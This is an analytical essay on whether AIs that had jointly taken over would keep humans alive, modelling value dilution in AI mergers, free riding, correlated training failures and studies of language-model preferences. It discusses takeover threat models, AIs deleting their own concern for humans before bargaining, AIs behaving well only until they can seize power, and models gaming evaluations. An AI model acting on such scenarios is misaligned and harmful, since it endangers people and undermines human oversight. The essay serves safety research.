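A merged AI makes one decision for all its parties, but separate AIs with a shared concern may each wait for someone else to contribute. Governments solve this problem for people by collecting taxes. Social pressure can work in communities of hundreds or thousands, but Forethought doubts that it works on a larger scale. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would make voluntary contracts good enough to solve the problem, but came to think that free riding is surprisingly hard to prevent.

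An assurance contract commits people to pay only if enough others sign. If everyone has to sign, one refusal or misjudgement ruins the deal. If 90% is enough, each person has a reason to hold out and let the others reach the threshold. Forethought modelled a thousand people who value a dollar of the shared good at 1% of a dollar of private goods, with a contract that takes effect if 90% sign. In the equilibrium where everyone is equally likely to sign, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With a hundred million people who value the shared good at 0.1%, it succeeds 99% of the time. At 0.001%, it almost never succeeds, although success would give each signer a benefit worth $900 for a $1 payment.

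AIs able to rewrite themselves could have another way to avoid contributing to the shared good. If an AI expects a deal that makes everyone who cares about that good contribute, it can remove its own concern before talks begin. Forethought discusses this for contracts, but it also applies to mergers. Suppose ten equal AIs each have an ε of 0.001 and one sets its own to zero. The merged weight on humans falls only to 0.0009, and that AI's own aims gain a little. If all ten do the same, the weight is zero. A merger therefore prevents free riding after the deal but not before it, unless the parties can check what each of them used to value and set the terms accordingly.

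AIs that reason alike might have less reason to free ride. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose can expect them to contribute if it does and hold back if it doesn't. Forethought thinks this could support very large spending on shared goals, even without contact between the agents, but is divided on how large the effect would be. Agents who reason alike may also have the same private aims, in which case their agreement favours those aims as much as the shared goals.

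Free riding is a smaller problem when the shared good takes few resources to provide. An AI willing to supply everything needed to keep humans alive does not need contributions from other AIs, but it does need their restraint, since side effects of their factories could kill humans. Outside a merger, it would have to persuade or compensate every other AI to leave humans room to live.

### What it costs to keep humans alive

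How much AIs would lose by sparing humans matters most if the human-regarding term is satiable. In the notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt assumes AIs that had taken over would probably expand their industry very fast. They might boil the oceans, take the Earth apart for materials, or destroy the conditions people need to live. Sparing humans would slow this expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. For an AI that plans to use resources far beyond the solar system, Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of everything it could eventually reach.

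That amount of resources would not necessarily let people keep their present lives. An AI might move them into shelters and ruin the Earth's surface, or upload them by scanning their brains and running the copies on computers. Preserving the Earth would take more than shelters would, though probably still less than a billionth of the resources. Keeping humans only as uploads might take about a trillionth. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death unless the person consents or would accept it after reflection.

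An AI that cared much more about the near future than the far future would have to sacrifice more to do all of this, because a month's delay could lose it more than a millionth of what it values. Competition could also increase the sacrifice, because an AI that slowed down for humans during an industrial race might lose a substantial part of its resources to rivals. A merger would end the race, so even if it diluted concern for humans, acting on the remaining concern could require a smaller sacrifice.

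### When dilution decides whether humans survive

Suppose that keeping humans alive and well takes a billionth (10⁻⁹) of all resources and fully satisfies the human-regarding term in an AI's values. Suppose also that the AIs' own aims are linear in resources, and that each AI that cares about humans gives that term a weight ε of 10⁻⁶. An AI that controlled everything would use a billionth of its resources on humans, because it would gain a millionth of its full range of value and lose only a billionth.

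If one AI in a merger of ten equal AIs cares about human welfare, the merged AI gives human welfare a weight of 10⁻⁷. If the AIs' other aims are all the same, giving up a billionth of the resources to keep humans alive lowers the merged AI's utility by a billionth of its full range. That loss is smaller than the weight on human welfare, so humans live. In a merger of ten thousand where only one AI cares, the weight is 10⁻¹⁰, which is too small, and humans die. If all the AIs care, the weight is 10⁻⁶ in both mergers, and humans live.

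The result changes if every AI has different aims. Ten thousand unrelated aims have a weight of only about 10⁻⁴ each, so giving up a billionth of the resources lowers the outcome's value to the merged AI by about 10⁻¹³. A weight of 10⁻¹⁰ on humans is then more than enough to justify giving them that billionth. Similarly, suppose the AIs divide the resources equally. The one that cares about humans has a ten-thousandth of the total and can keep them alive with a hundred-thousandth of its own share.

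| Equal parties | AIs that care | Merged weight | Humans survive if own aims are all the same | Humans survive if own aims are all different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One | 10⁻⁷ | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | One | 10⁻¹⁰ | No | Yes |
| 10 | All | 10⁻⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | All | 10⁻⁶ | Yes | Yes |

In general, the merged AI keeps humans alive if the weight of human welfare relative to the main rival aim is larger than the share of resources needed for human survival. Dilution changes the outcome only if ε is larger than that share and the relative weight after the merger is smaller than it. If the AIs share all their other aims and only one cares about humans, this happens once the number of equal parties exceeds ε divided by that share, which is a thousand in the example.

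With ten parties, dilution matters only if ε lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. Below that range, even an AI that cared would let humans die if it acted alone, and above it, the merged AI saves them although only one party cares. Nobody knows ε to within several powers of ten, so it would be something of a coincidence if it fell in so narrow a range. With ten thousand parties, the range runs from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, so ε could more easily fall within it. The range moves up if saving humans means giving up more. If impatience raised that sacrifice to 10⁻⁶, the same merger of ten AIs would save humans only if the one that cared had an ε above 10⁻⁵.

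Dilution could also change how humans survive. Suppose the AIs think uploaded people are worth 90% as much as people living in their bodies, and uploading takes a trillionth of the resources. At a merged weight of 10⁻⁷, the remaining 10% is worth 10⁻⁸, which justifies using a billionth of the resources to keep people in their bodies. At a weight of 10⁻¹⁰, that 10% is worth only 10⁻¹¹, so an AI whose parties all had the same aims of their own would upload everyone.

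### Whether slight concern leads to slight spending

The threshold argument assumes that a little concern for humans is enough to secure them something that takes few resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes a related assumption, that an AI enclosing the Sun to collect its energy would leave a gap for us because the Earth receives only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18, which Arnault could easily afford but would not send.

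Arnault's refusal shows that a low price is not a reason to pay, but it doesn't show what he would do for someone he cared about slightly. Critics of Greenblatt object more directly that a billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. An AI could mildly prefer a world with humans and still prefer to have the galaxy. If it values additional stars linearly, it chooses the galaxy over humanity, however small a part of its total wealth the galaxy is.

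A reader's comment below the notes for Redwood Research gives a numerical example. An AI counts each human it kills as a loss of 1 and each star it uses for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000, so killing eight billion people is as bad to it as losing eight million stars. The AI would accept a loss that is very large by ordinary standards, such as the solar system, to avoid killing them. But it would let them die if the delay needed to save them meant losing a galaxy.

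Greenblatt has replied that the slight concern relevant to the argument is a willingness to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning how large they are. A preference that disappears when a galaxy is at stake does not count. Greenblatt thinks AIs could well have the stronger kind, since people often do. For example, most people would not kill a planet's inhabitants to gain another galaxy. Critics answer that such attitudes come from human psychology, and that training for capability would tend to remove them.

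The dispute is partly about the size of ε. On the zero-one scale, an AI with linear aims of its own has an ε above 10⁻⁹ only if it would give up a billionth of everything for humans, so the objection amounts to saying that most AIs with a mild preference for humans have a much smaller ε. The dispute is also about the shape of the preference, because a fixed-share preference guarantees some spending on humans at any level of wealth. Observing that a model prefers human survival when nothing else is at stake doesn't establish the size of ε or the shape of the preference.

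### How likely enough concern is

In the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that AIs would have some small motive to spare humans, whether care or payment. He puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20%, because the AIs might be impatient, race each other, or never get around to such a minor goal. This gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is sufficient. Greenblatt also sees about a 30% chance of a large motive, with a weight of more than a thousandth, which would overcome most of these obstacles. This possibility lowers the 20% to about 15%.

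Greenblatt later estimated about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about humans for their own sake to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping them alive. The reader who gave the example of the stars put the chance that training would produce such concern at about 1%, arguing that it would require much of alignment to have gone right, in which case AIs would probably not have taken over. The difference between 35% and 1% affects the odds of survival far more than the dilution caused by ten parties does.

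If an AI gives human welfare a weight above a thousandth, diluting that weight in a merger poses little danger to human survival. With one such AI among ten thousand equal parties, the merged weight would exceed 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the weight needed under Greenblatt's upper estimate of the resources survival would take. If the weight is near 10⁻⁹, even a small merger could dilute it below what survival requires.

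A slight concern for humans would also do little to protect them before the AIs have secured control. Killing many people might make a takeover more likely to succeed, and an AI that cared only slightly about them would not accept a much higher risk of failure to spare them. Greenblatt guesses that, on average, half of all people would die in a takeover, and that the chance of extinction is 25%. The weight that the merged AIs give to human welfare therefore matters most for people who survive until the AIs agree on a compromise.

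### Bargaining over a powerless third person

People also bargain over others who have no say. In *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, Schwaninger (2021) tested what happens when the bargainers care about such a person to different degrees. The experiment took place in Vienna in 2018 with 144 students. In each of 20 rounds, pairs of students had two minutes to divide 72 points between themselves and a third student who could not take part. The bargainers' partners changed from round to round. Each pair could exchange any number of numerical offers but could not talk, and if they failed to agree, all three students got nothing.

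Schwaninger analysed the last 15 rounds, after the students had learned the game. Of 720 negotiations, 703 ended in agreement, and the third student received something in 456 of those agreements (64.9%). The bargainers kept equal amounts in 94.1% of those 456. The third student most often got nothing (35.1% of agreements) or an equal third of the points (24.4%). In another 10%, the third student got exactly a sixth, which may have been a compromise between the two.

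Each of the same students also acted alone as a dictator, dividing 72 points among themselves and two others. They gave each recipient 17.2% on average, somewhat more than the excluded student received in the bargaining game. Students who gave more as dictators also tended to push for a larger share for the excluded student when bargaining. But the result depended heavily on their partner, and many gave that student nothing with one partner and a third with another.

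If the two bargainers had averaged their generosity, more results would have fallen in the middle. Schwaninger explains the pattern with the Nash bargaining solution, applied to people who dislike having more than others and dislike having less even more strongly. The model explains about 79% of the variation in what the third student got. It gives each bargainer a weight for how much they dislike having more. If the two weights sum to at least four thirds, the model predicts an equal three-way split, and if the sum is much smaller, it predicts nothing for the third student. For example, a bargainer with a weight of 0.45 would agree to give the third student nothing if the partner's weight were 0.7, but a full third if it were 0.9.

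The students were very reluctant to sacrifice alone. They made 890 counteroffers that raised the third student's share, but the proposer offered to give up more than the other bargainer in only 31 of these, and in none of the 720 first offers. One generous bargainer could sometimes bring about an equal split, but the third student usually got nothing if the other bargainer refused to match the sacrifice.

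If AIs bargained like this, a concern held by only one party could disappear altogether instead of shrinking in proportion, and a shared preference would affect the outcome more than the merged weight suggests. But the students' behaviour seems to come from a dislike of ending up with less than their partner, which AIs may not share. An equal split also required each bargainer to give up 12 of the 36 points they could have kept, whereas an AI might be able to save humans with less than a billionth of its resources. One AI might therefore do so whether or not the others contributed as much.

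## Many separate chances or one shared chance

Suppose that five equally powerful AIs merge and that each has a 30% chance of caring about humans. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of them cares is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so there is about an 83% chance that at least one does. If a single common cause determines whether they care, then either all five do or none do, and the chance that at least one cares is only 30%.

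If humans need at least three of the five AIs to care, the common cause is better for them. Three or more AIs care only 16% of the time when the chances are independent, while all five care 30% of the time when the chance is shared. Both cases average one and a half caring AIs and a merged weight of 0.3ε, and the common cause changes only how widely the results vary.

The number of AIs that must care about human welfare depends on how much weight the merged AI must give it for humans to survive. If m of the five AIs care, each with weight ε, the merged weight is mε/5. If the AIs' own aims are all the same and keeping humans alive takes a billionth of all resources, the merged weight has to exceed 10⁻⁹.

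| AIs that must care | Range of ε, in billionths | Odds with separate chances | Odds with one shared chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Above 5 | 83% | 30% |
| Two | 2.5 to 5 | 47% | 30% |
| Three | 1.7 to 2.5 | 16% | 30% |
| Four | 1.25 to 1.7 | 3% | 30% |
| Five | 1 to 1.25 | 0.2% | 30% |

So the shared chance gives humans better odds of survival only if ε is between 1 and 2.5 billionths. Above that range separate chances are better, and below it humans die even if all five AIs care. If the AIs' own aims are all different, both limits of the range are divided by five. Since ε could be almost anywhere across several powers of ten, separate chances look better for bare survival.

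In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai describe the same effect in safety engineering. They imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where any one that works is enough to prevent a disaster. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

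The bottom row of the table also applies if a single uncaring AI could kill everyone before any merger took place. Humans would then need all five AIs to care, which would almost never happen if each had a separate chance of caring. This is one argument for having few AI projects.

A shared chance also does better when humans hope for much more than survival. Take a thousand AIs with unrelated aims, linear preferences and, in those that care about humans, an ε of 0.002. The merged AI spends everything on humans if more than 500 of them care, and nothing otherwise. If each AI has a separate 30% chance of caring, about 300 will care, and the number will practically never reach 500. If they share one 30% chance, all of them care or none do, so humans get everything 30% of the time. For AIs with fixed-share preferences, expected spending on humans is the same whether the chances are separate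 or shared. Five such AIs with an ε of 0.001 would give humans 0.03% of all resources on average. The chance that humans get nothing, however, is 17% with separate chances and 70% with a shared one.

### Chances that describe our ignorance

A LessWrong post, *sufficiently many godzillas as an alignment strategy*, proposes building many different AIs at once so that at least a few turn out aligned. It compares one AI that has a 10% chance of being aligned with groups of ten, a hundred or ten thousand AIs in which exactly a tenth are aligned. A commenter replied that many people who give a 10% chance mean that if companies build many AIs, there is a 10% chance that all of them are aligned and a 90% chance that none are. On this view, alignment either happens by default or it doesn't, and the 10% reflects our uncertainty about which is true.

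Ignorance of this kind makes the chances dependent even if each training run has its own element of luck. Suppose current methods give each AI either a 55% chance of caring or a 5% chance, and we think the two possibilities are equally likely. Any one AI still has a 30% chance overall. But the chance that at least one of five cares falls from 83% to 60%, and the chance that at least three do rises from 16% to 30%.

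Greenblatt's 35% estimate is a shared chance because it concerns AIs in general. Treating it as a separate chance for each of five AIs would raise the chance that at least one cares to 88%.

In practice, the dependence is stronger for some training failures than for others. If training tends to replace what people want with simpler stand-ins, different companies' AIs will probably acquire similar ones. If it leaves AIs with more or less random goals, even companies that use the same methods could end up with very different AIs. Another LessWrong post, *homogeneity vs heterogeneity in ai takeoff scenarios*, considers a world of similar AIs, where the first advanced system's alignment would largely determine whether later ones are aligned.

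### Common causes, family causes and accidents

To describe cases between fully separate and fully shared chances, we can divide each AI's weight for humans into parts:

εᵢ = μ + C + Fₖ + Uᵢ

Here μ is the average we expect, C is a deviation common to all AIs, Fₖ is a deviation shared by the AIs of one developer or model family k, and Uᵢ is a deviation specific to AI i. The deviations average zero and are independent. C might come from text that every company trains on, Fₖ from one company's post-training, and Uᵢ from chance events in a single training run.

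Let σ² be the variance of each AI's ε, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, which here is the fraction of the variance that comes from causes they share. The merged weight of N equally powerful AIs is the average of their ε's. To find its variance, we add N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divide by N². The result is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

If the AIs were independent, the variance of the merged weight would be σ²/N. If they are correlated, we are as uncertain about that weight as we would be with a smaller effective number of independent AIs, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

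With ten AIs and a ρ of 0.8, the variance of the merged weight is 0.82σ² and the effective number is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. Adding more AIs barely raises the effective number. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) prove in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it can't exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive, so the limit here is 1.25.

Suppose that five developers each contribute two AIs, and that half the variance comes from C, 30% from the family deviations Fₖ and 20% from the private deviations Uᵢ. The merger averages five family deviations, one per developer, and ten private ones, so the variance of the merged weight is (0.5 + 0.3/5 + 0.2/10)σ² = 0.58σ², and the effective number is about 1.7. If each developer contributed twenty AIs, the effective number would rise only to 1.8. If fifty developers contributed two each, it would be just under 2, the limit set by C.

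Researchers already use this formula for language models that grade other models' answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that nine models from seven families count as about 2.2 independent judges, and Hossain and colleagues put three leading models from different companies at 1.4. These figures concern mistakes, and models that make the same mistakes need not have the same preferences. The number also depends on what researchers measure. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that a panel of 32 models counts as about two judges by one measure and as four to six and a half by another. Ten AIs could likewise have an effective number near one for concern about humans and a much larger one for their own aims, which would raise the relative weight of human welfare in a merger.

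The effective number describes the spread of an average, but the odds that at least one AI cares also depend on how the dependence between the AIs arises. In the example with 55% and 5% chances, ρ is about 0.3. Five AIs would also have a ρ of 0.3 if there were a 30% probability that one common cause settled the outcome for all of them and a 70% probability that their chances were separate. At least one would then care 67% of the time instead of 60%, and at least three would care 20% of the time instead of 30%.

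Comparing the AIs with one another won't reveal C. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for AI judges whose scores combine an answer's true quality with each judge's error. Lowering the true quality and raising every judge's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged, so the judges' disagreements contain no information about an error they all share. Suppose ten models all score well on a test of concern for humans. They might all care, or they might all have learned which answers the test rewards, and the differences between their scores would look the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures of quality can separate the shared error from noise in the measures, provided the measures' own errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors.

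### Kindness and hostility

An AI could also have a negative ε and give up resources to make humans worse off. If five of ten equal AIs have an ε of 0.001 and the other five have −0.001, the merged weight is zero. If a flaw in their shared training pushes all ten to −0.001, the merged weight is −0.001, and adding more AIs with the same flaw does not change it.

Merging rarely cancels independent deviations exactly, but it does shrink them. Suppose ε follows a bell curve with an average of 0.0005 and a standard deviation of 0.001. A single AI is hostile 31% of the time. A merger of ten independent AIs is hostile only about 6% of the time, because the standard deviation falls to about 0.0003. With a ρ of 0.8, the standard deviation falls only to 0.0009, and the merged AI is hostile 29% of the time, almost as often as a single AI.

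These results reverse if the average weight is −0.0005. Ten independent AIs would then produce a hostile merger 94% of the time, compared with 71% when ρ is 0.8. Independence brings the outcome closer to the average that training produces, so it helps humans only if that average is positive. Even a weight of −10⁻⁷ could be dangerous, because a merged AI would spend a billionth of its resources on harming people if that were enough to bring about their worst outcome.

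The same is true of odd ideas about what is good for people. If ten AIs each have their own strange demand about how people should live, merging them dilutes each demand, but a demand that all ten learned from common training keeps its full weight.

### When no AI cares in the right way

In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that a thousand AIs with slightly different strange goals are no better for humanity than one. In their view, people would remain happy, healthy and free only if some of the AIs wanted exactly that, so that keeping people around was the most efficient way for those AIs to achieve their goals.

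They do allow that building a great many AIs could help if people knew how to make one in ten good. The good ones might then strike a deal that gets humanity perhaps a tenth of the universe. But they think present training methods come nowhere near a 10% success rate.

Their argument is about each AI's chance of caring in the right way, and the arithmetic supports it. If that chance is one in a million, a thousand independent AIs have about one chance in a thousand of including one that does. If it is 1%, it takes 69 independent AIs to have an even chance of including one. With the correlations discussed above, it could take far more, or no number might be enough.

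The deal for a tenth of the universe also requires AIs whose main aim is human flourishing, with an ε near 1, which is a much higher standard than the slight concern that might keep humans alive. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think slight concern would help much. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they object to treating alignment as a single scale, on which an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice and will leave humanity a fair share. An AI could have slightly human-like preferences in many ways, and they expect most of these to bring people nothing good. This objection is stronger against hopes for flourishing than against hopes for survival, because an AI with quite a distorted idea of human welfare could still count extinction as a loss.

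### Competition for a human user

Game theory offers a more hopeful view of variety. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) consider a user who must choose an action and can consult several AIs that know things she doesn't. None of the AIs has exactly her goals. The theorem requires her utility function to lie near the convex hull of theirs. This means that some weighted average of the AIs' utilities, with non-negative weights that sum to one, must come within a margin δ of her utility for every action and every state of the world, after adding a constant if necessary.

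In one example, a doctor consults several medical AIs. Each AI's utility function favours good treatment, but also the drugs of one manufacturer. Every drug has only one manufacturer, so one AI's gain from a biased prescription is a loss for the others. If every manufacturer has an AI in the market, averaging the AIs' utility functions cancels the biases and gives exactly the doctor's utility function.

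In the simplest version of the game, each AI or its developer commits to a rule for conversing, as a company does when it releases a model with fixed weights. The user works out how well she would do with each AI and consults only the best one. Collina and colleagues prove that in any Nash equilibrium, where no AI can do better by changing only its own rule, her expected utility is within 2δ of what a perfectly aligned AI would give her.

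The proof is by contradiction. If she did worse than that, any of the AIs could switch to the rule a perfectly aligned AI would use, and she would choose that AI. In equilibrium no AI gains by switching, so every AI likes the present outcome at least as much as the one she would get from the aligned rule. Every weighted average of their utilities is therefore at least as high under the present outcome. But one of those averages is within δ of her own utility, so she can't be losing more than 2δ, which contradicts the assumption. A similar result holds for a user who consults all the AIs at once, provided that an aligned AI could teach her which action is best.

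The AIs also have to respond to one another. In another example, a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence attorney whose utilities add up exactly to the judge's. If each advocate shapes the evidence as though the other didn't exist, the judge gets an expected utility of 5/3, compared with 2 under full information.

The convex-hull condition could hold because developers all try to match the user's goals and err in different ways. Collina and colleagues show that if the errors are independent and average zero, the plain average of enough AIs' utilities will satisfy the condition. With ten possible actions, ten states of the world and utilities between 0 and 1, their formula requires 415 AIs to be 95% sure of a margin of 0.1, and more than 41,000 for 0.01. This argument fails if the AIs share a bias. If every AI's utility is off by 0.2 in the same direction on the same outcomes, the average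 is also off by about 0.2, however many AIs there are.

In a test of the condition, a language model rated 1,000 moral scenarios under 100 rewordings of a prompt that told it to judge like an ordinary person. The best weighted average of the 100 had about half the squared error of the best single rewording. For movie ratings, it reduced the error by about 71%, but the unweighted average did worse than the best single rewording. The condition requires only that some set of weights fit the user, and in the experiments a computer found that set by comparing the ratings with the right answers.

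The theorem assumes that the AIs' goals surround the human one. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this, so the theorem is compatible with their argument. If every AI's utility depends only on the number of paperclips or staples, no average of those utilities comes close to a preference for human welfare.

### The same theorem after a takeover

The user in this game has power because she chooses the action, so an AI that wants to influence the outcome has to offer advice good enough for her to follow. *Why did you pick this setup?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes a world that seems mostly fine until, one ordinary day, coordinated AIs become able to exclude humans from decisions. The AIs could then act without anyone's consent. The step in the proof where the user switches to an AI with a better rule would no longer apply, because her choice would not affect the outcome.

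A merger also removes the competition between the AIs. AIs in a Nash equilibrium may still gain by merging, because the equilibrium only rules out gains from changes that one AI makes alone. After the merger there is only one utility function, so the convex hull shrinks to a point. The condition then holds only if the compromise goal is close to the human one.

Two of the assumptions could fail even before a takeover. The first is that the user understands the AIs' rules and draws the right conclusions from what they tell her. If an AI behaves well only until it can seize power, she has misjudged its rule. The second is that the AIs keep to their rules. Collina and colleagues note that this assumption suits today's models, which keep little memory between conversations, better than it would suit AIs that change over time.

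A takeover needn't change what the AIs want, so some weighted average of their goals might still match human welfare. But the weights that produce this match are chosen to fit human preferences, while AIs bargaining with each other would weight each AI's goals by its power. Suppose two AIs both value human welfare, but one also wants some further outcome X and the other wants equally strongly to prevent it. If they have equal power, their preferences about X cancel and only human welfare remains. If the first AI has 70% of the power, the compromise goal keeps 40% (70% minus 30%) of that AI's preference for X, even where X harms people.

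## Measuring how alike the models' preferences are

The arithmetic so far treats each AI's ε as known, but nobody can read ε directly from a trained model, so an assessor has to estimate it from the model's choices. The most useful choices are those in which people gain only if the model gives up something it wants for itself.

Suppose a model is indifferent between raising human welfare by a tenth of the range from worst to best and raising the success of its own aims by a hundredth of their range. Then ε × 0.1 = (1 − ε) × 0.01, so ε, the weight the model gives to human welfare, is about 0.09. An assessor who found this point of indifference for a model from each developer, using the same scale, could compare the results.

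If a model gives up nothing by choosing one outcome over another, its choice shows only the sign of ε. For example, when two outcomes differ only in how people fare, models with ε values of 0.5 and 10⁻⁹ give the same answer.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) came closest to estimating such a coefficient. The researchers had language models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. From the moves, they estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, the other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. A player may cooperate because it cares about the others, because it expects a favour in return, or because it has misjudged them, so counting cooperative moves would not have been enough. The researchers therefore estimated the weights together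 with several kinds of imperfect decision-making, such as planning only one step ahead or repeating the last move out of habit.

Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the other two, but estimates from 15 standard preference tests, most from behavioural economics, did not consistently predict play in the games. The weights also partly measure how well a model plays a part, because Abels and colleagues used 24 character descriptions to tell the models which priorities to adopt. The "others" in the games were fellow players, not humanity.

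### Why the correlation between two rankings is a different quantity

Most studies report how similarly two models rank a list of outcomes. Suppose two models each score 100 outcomes as 1 or −1, and five of the outcomes concern human welfare. If the models agree on the other 95 and disagree on all five, their scores have a correlation of about 0.9. If they agree on the five but their other scores are unrelated, the correlation is about 0.05.

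A merger of the pair with the low correlation would be much better for humans. Both models in that pair have a preference for human welfare and their own aims differ, so merging them raises the relative weight of human welfare. In the pair with the high correlation, the models' preferences about humans cancel out, while their own aims keep their full weight.

We also can't use a correlation between rankings in place of ρ, the correlation used earlier to find the effective number of independent AIs. ρ describes whether two AIs' values of ε tend to differ in the same direction from what we expected before training. A correlation between rankings compares two finished models across many outcomes, most of which have nothing to do with ε. Two models' rankings could have a correlation of 0.9 even if their values of ε came from unrelated accidents of training.

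### More capable models rank outcomes more alike

The best-known evidence of convergence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each question asked the model which of two outcomes it would prefer, and the model had to answer with only A or B. The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate the probability that the model would prefer one outcome to the other.

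They converted these probabilities into utilities with a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve. If outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and y has μᵧ and σᵧ², the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model picks x half the time. If x is ahead by one unit of the combined spread in the denominator, the model picks it about 84% of the time. A computer then searches for the averages and variances that best reproduce all the answers.

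This gives each model a list of 500 average utilities. Mazeika and colleagues compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, 0 when they point in unrelated directions and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For lists that average zero, it equals the ordinary correlation. The similarity between models rose substantially with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, across different model families. The models' views on 150 US policy proposals were also closely similar. The researchers suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause, but they did not test that in this experiment.

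Some of the trend could come from declining noise rather than from preferences becoming more alike. The weaker models answered less consistently, and random errors lower the correlation even between models with identical underlying preferences. If half the variance in each list is random, two such models have a correlation of only 0.5.

These were all stated preferences, since nothing happened after the model answered A or B. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison of 20 models from ten providers, made each model start on the task it picked. In one experiment, the models chose between questions of ten types, and the median correlation between two models' rankings of the types was about 0.79. Nearly every model preferred questions that invited the kind of reflective writing models produce when left to themselves, and all 20 avoided questions asking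 for ethical judgements and those asking for product recommendations.

When the models chose between professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy, the correlations were lower, around 0.5 to 0.6, and several pairs of models had correlations near zero or slightly negative. Models tended to agree with others of similar strength. With only nine or ten items to rank, unrelated rankings typically have a correlation about 0.33 above or below zero by chance, so the result for any one pair of models means little.

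When the models were given free time to write whatever they liked, their essays were very similar, and a model that labelled them called 336 of 400 contemplative. Their choices differed more when they had a computer with web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. These preferences concern the models' own activities, so they are some evidence of how far the models' aims overlap. But they are very different from aims that would compete for the resources of a solar system.

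### Whether models put human welfare near the top

Two recent comparisons use the ten kinds of value in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include power, achievement, stimulation and security. Two others, benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), come close to concern for humans.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The researchers asked each model 242 of the survey's questions in 625 background situations, which came to about 150,000 queries per model. They scored the answers by deciding whether each question counts for, against or not at all towards each of the ten values, then adding up the results. The scores give every model and every person a position in a ten-dimensional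 space.

On a map that flattens the ten dimensions to two, which can distort distances, the models formed tight clusters at the edge of the human population or beyond it. People were on average 0.527 from the global human average, while the leading closed-source models in the study's main table were 0.984 from it. Distances for the closed-source models in the table ranged from 0.536 to 1.505. Most of these models were closest to a type that covers about a tenth of the respondents and is marked by high scores for stimulation, power and self-direction. These distances are measured from the human average, so two models equally far from it can still be far from each other.

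The same table lists the top three values of 22 models. Benevolence is among them for only six models and is never first. If each model's top three were drawn at random from the ten values, benevolence would appear in about 6.6 of the lists on average. Of the 12 closed-source models, 11 have stimulation in their top three, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro has benevolence, in third place. Universalism is in the top three for eight of the 22 models, and half of the 22 have neither universalism nor benevolence.

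That result would be bad news for humans if the scores measured what their labels suggest, but they may not. Benevolence is also missing from the top three values in the global human average and in all five human types that Zhang and colleagues identified, and power ranks second in the human average. People commonly care about those close to them, so the low scores may come from how the survey questions map onto the ten values.

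*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire that Schwartz and colleagues designed for these values and got a very different ranking. Its ten models, five from the United States and five from China, put self-direction, universalism and benevolence at the top, and most showed little preference for stimulation. Both studies tested GPT-4o and Kimi K2, and in the table by Zhang and colleagues both models have stimulation first and benevolence outside the top three. The two ways of measuring the same ten values therefore give different answers on whether these models put much weight on other people. Gemini 2.5 Pro is unusual in both studies. It is the furthest from the human average in the study by Zhang and colleagues and the least similar to other models on the questionnaire.

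### Agreement in dilemmas

Huang and colleagues also compared what models declare with what they choose in practical dilemmas. They collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote possible responses, each meant to express one of the ten values, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 questions with four options each. A model's profile is how often it picked the options for each value.

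The profiles of every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 to 1.00, whether their developers were American or Chinese. Among 47 human participants, correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this difference between models and people comes from the study's design. Each person answered about 110 questions, so a value typically depended on only about 11 of that person's choices. Most models answered all 15,000 questions in five wordings, which leaves almost no random variation in their profiles. The average of the human profiles also had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' choices.

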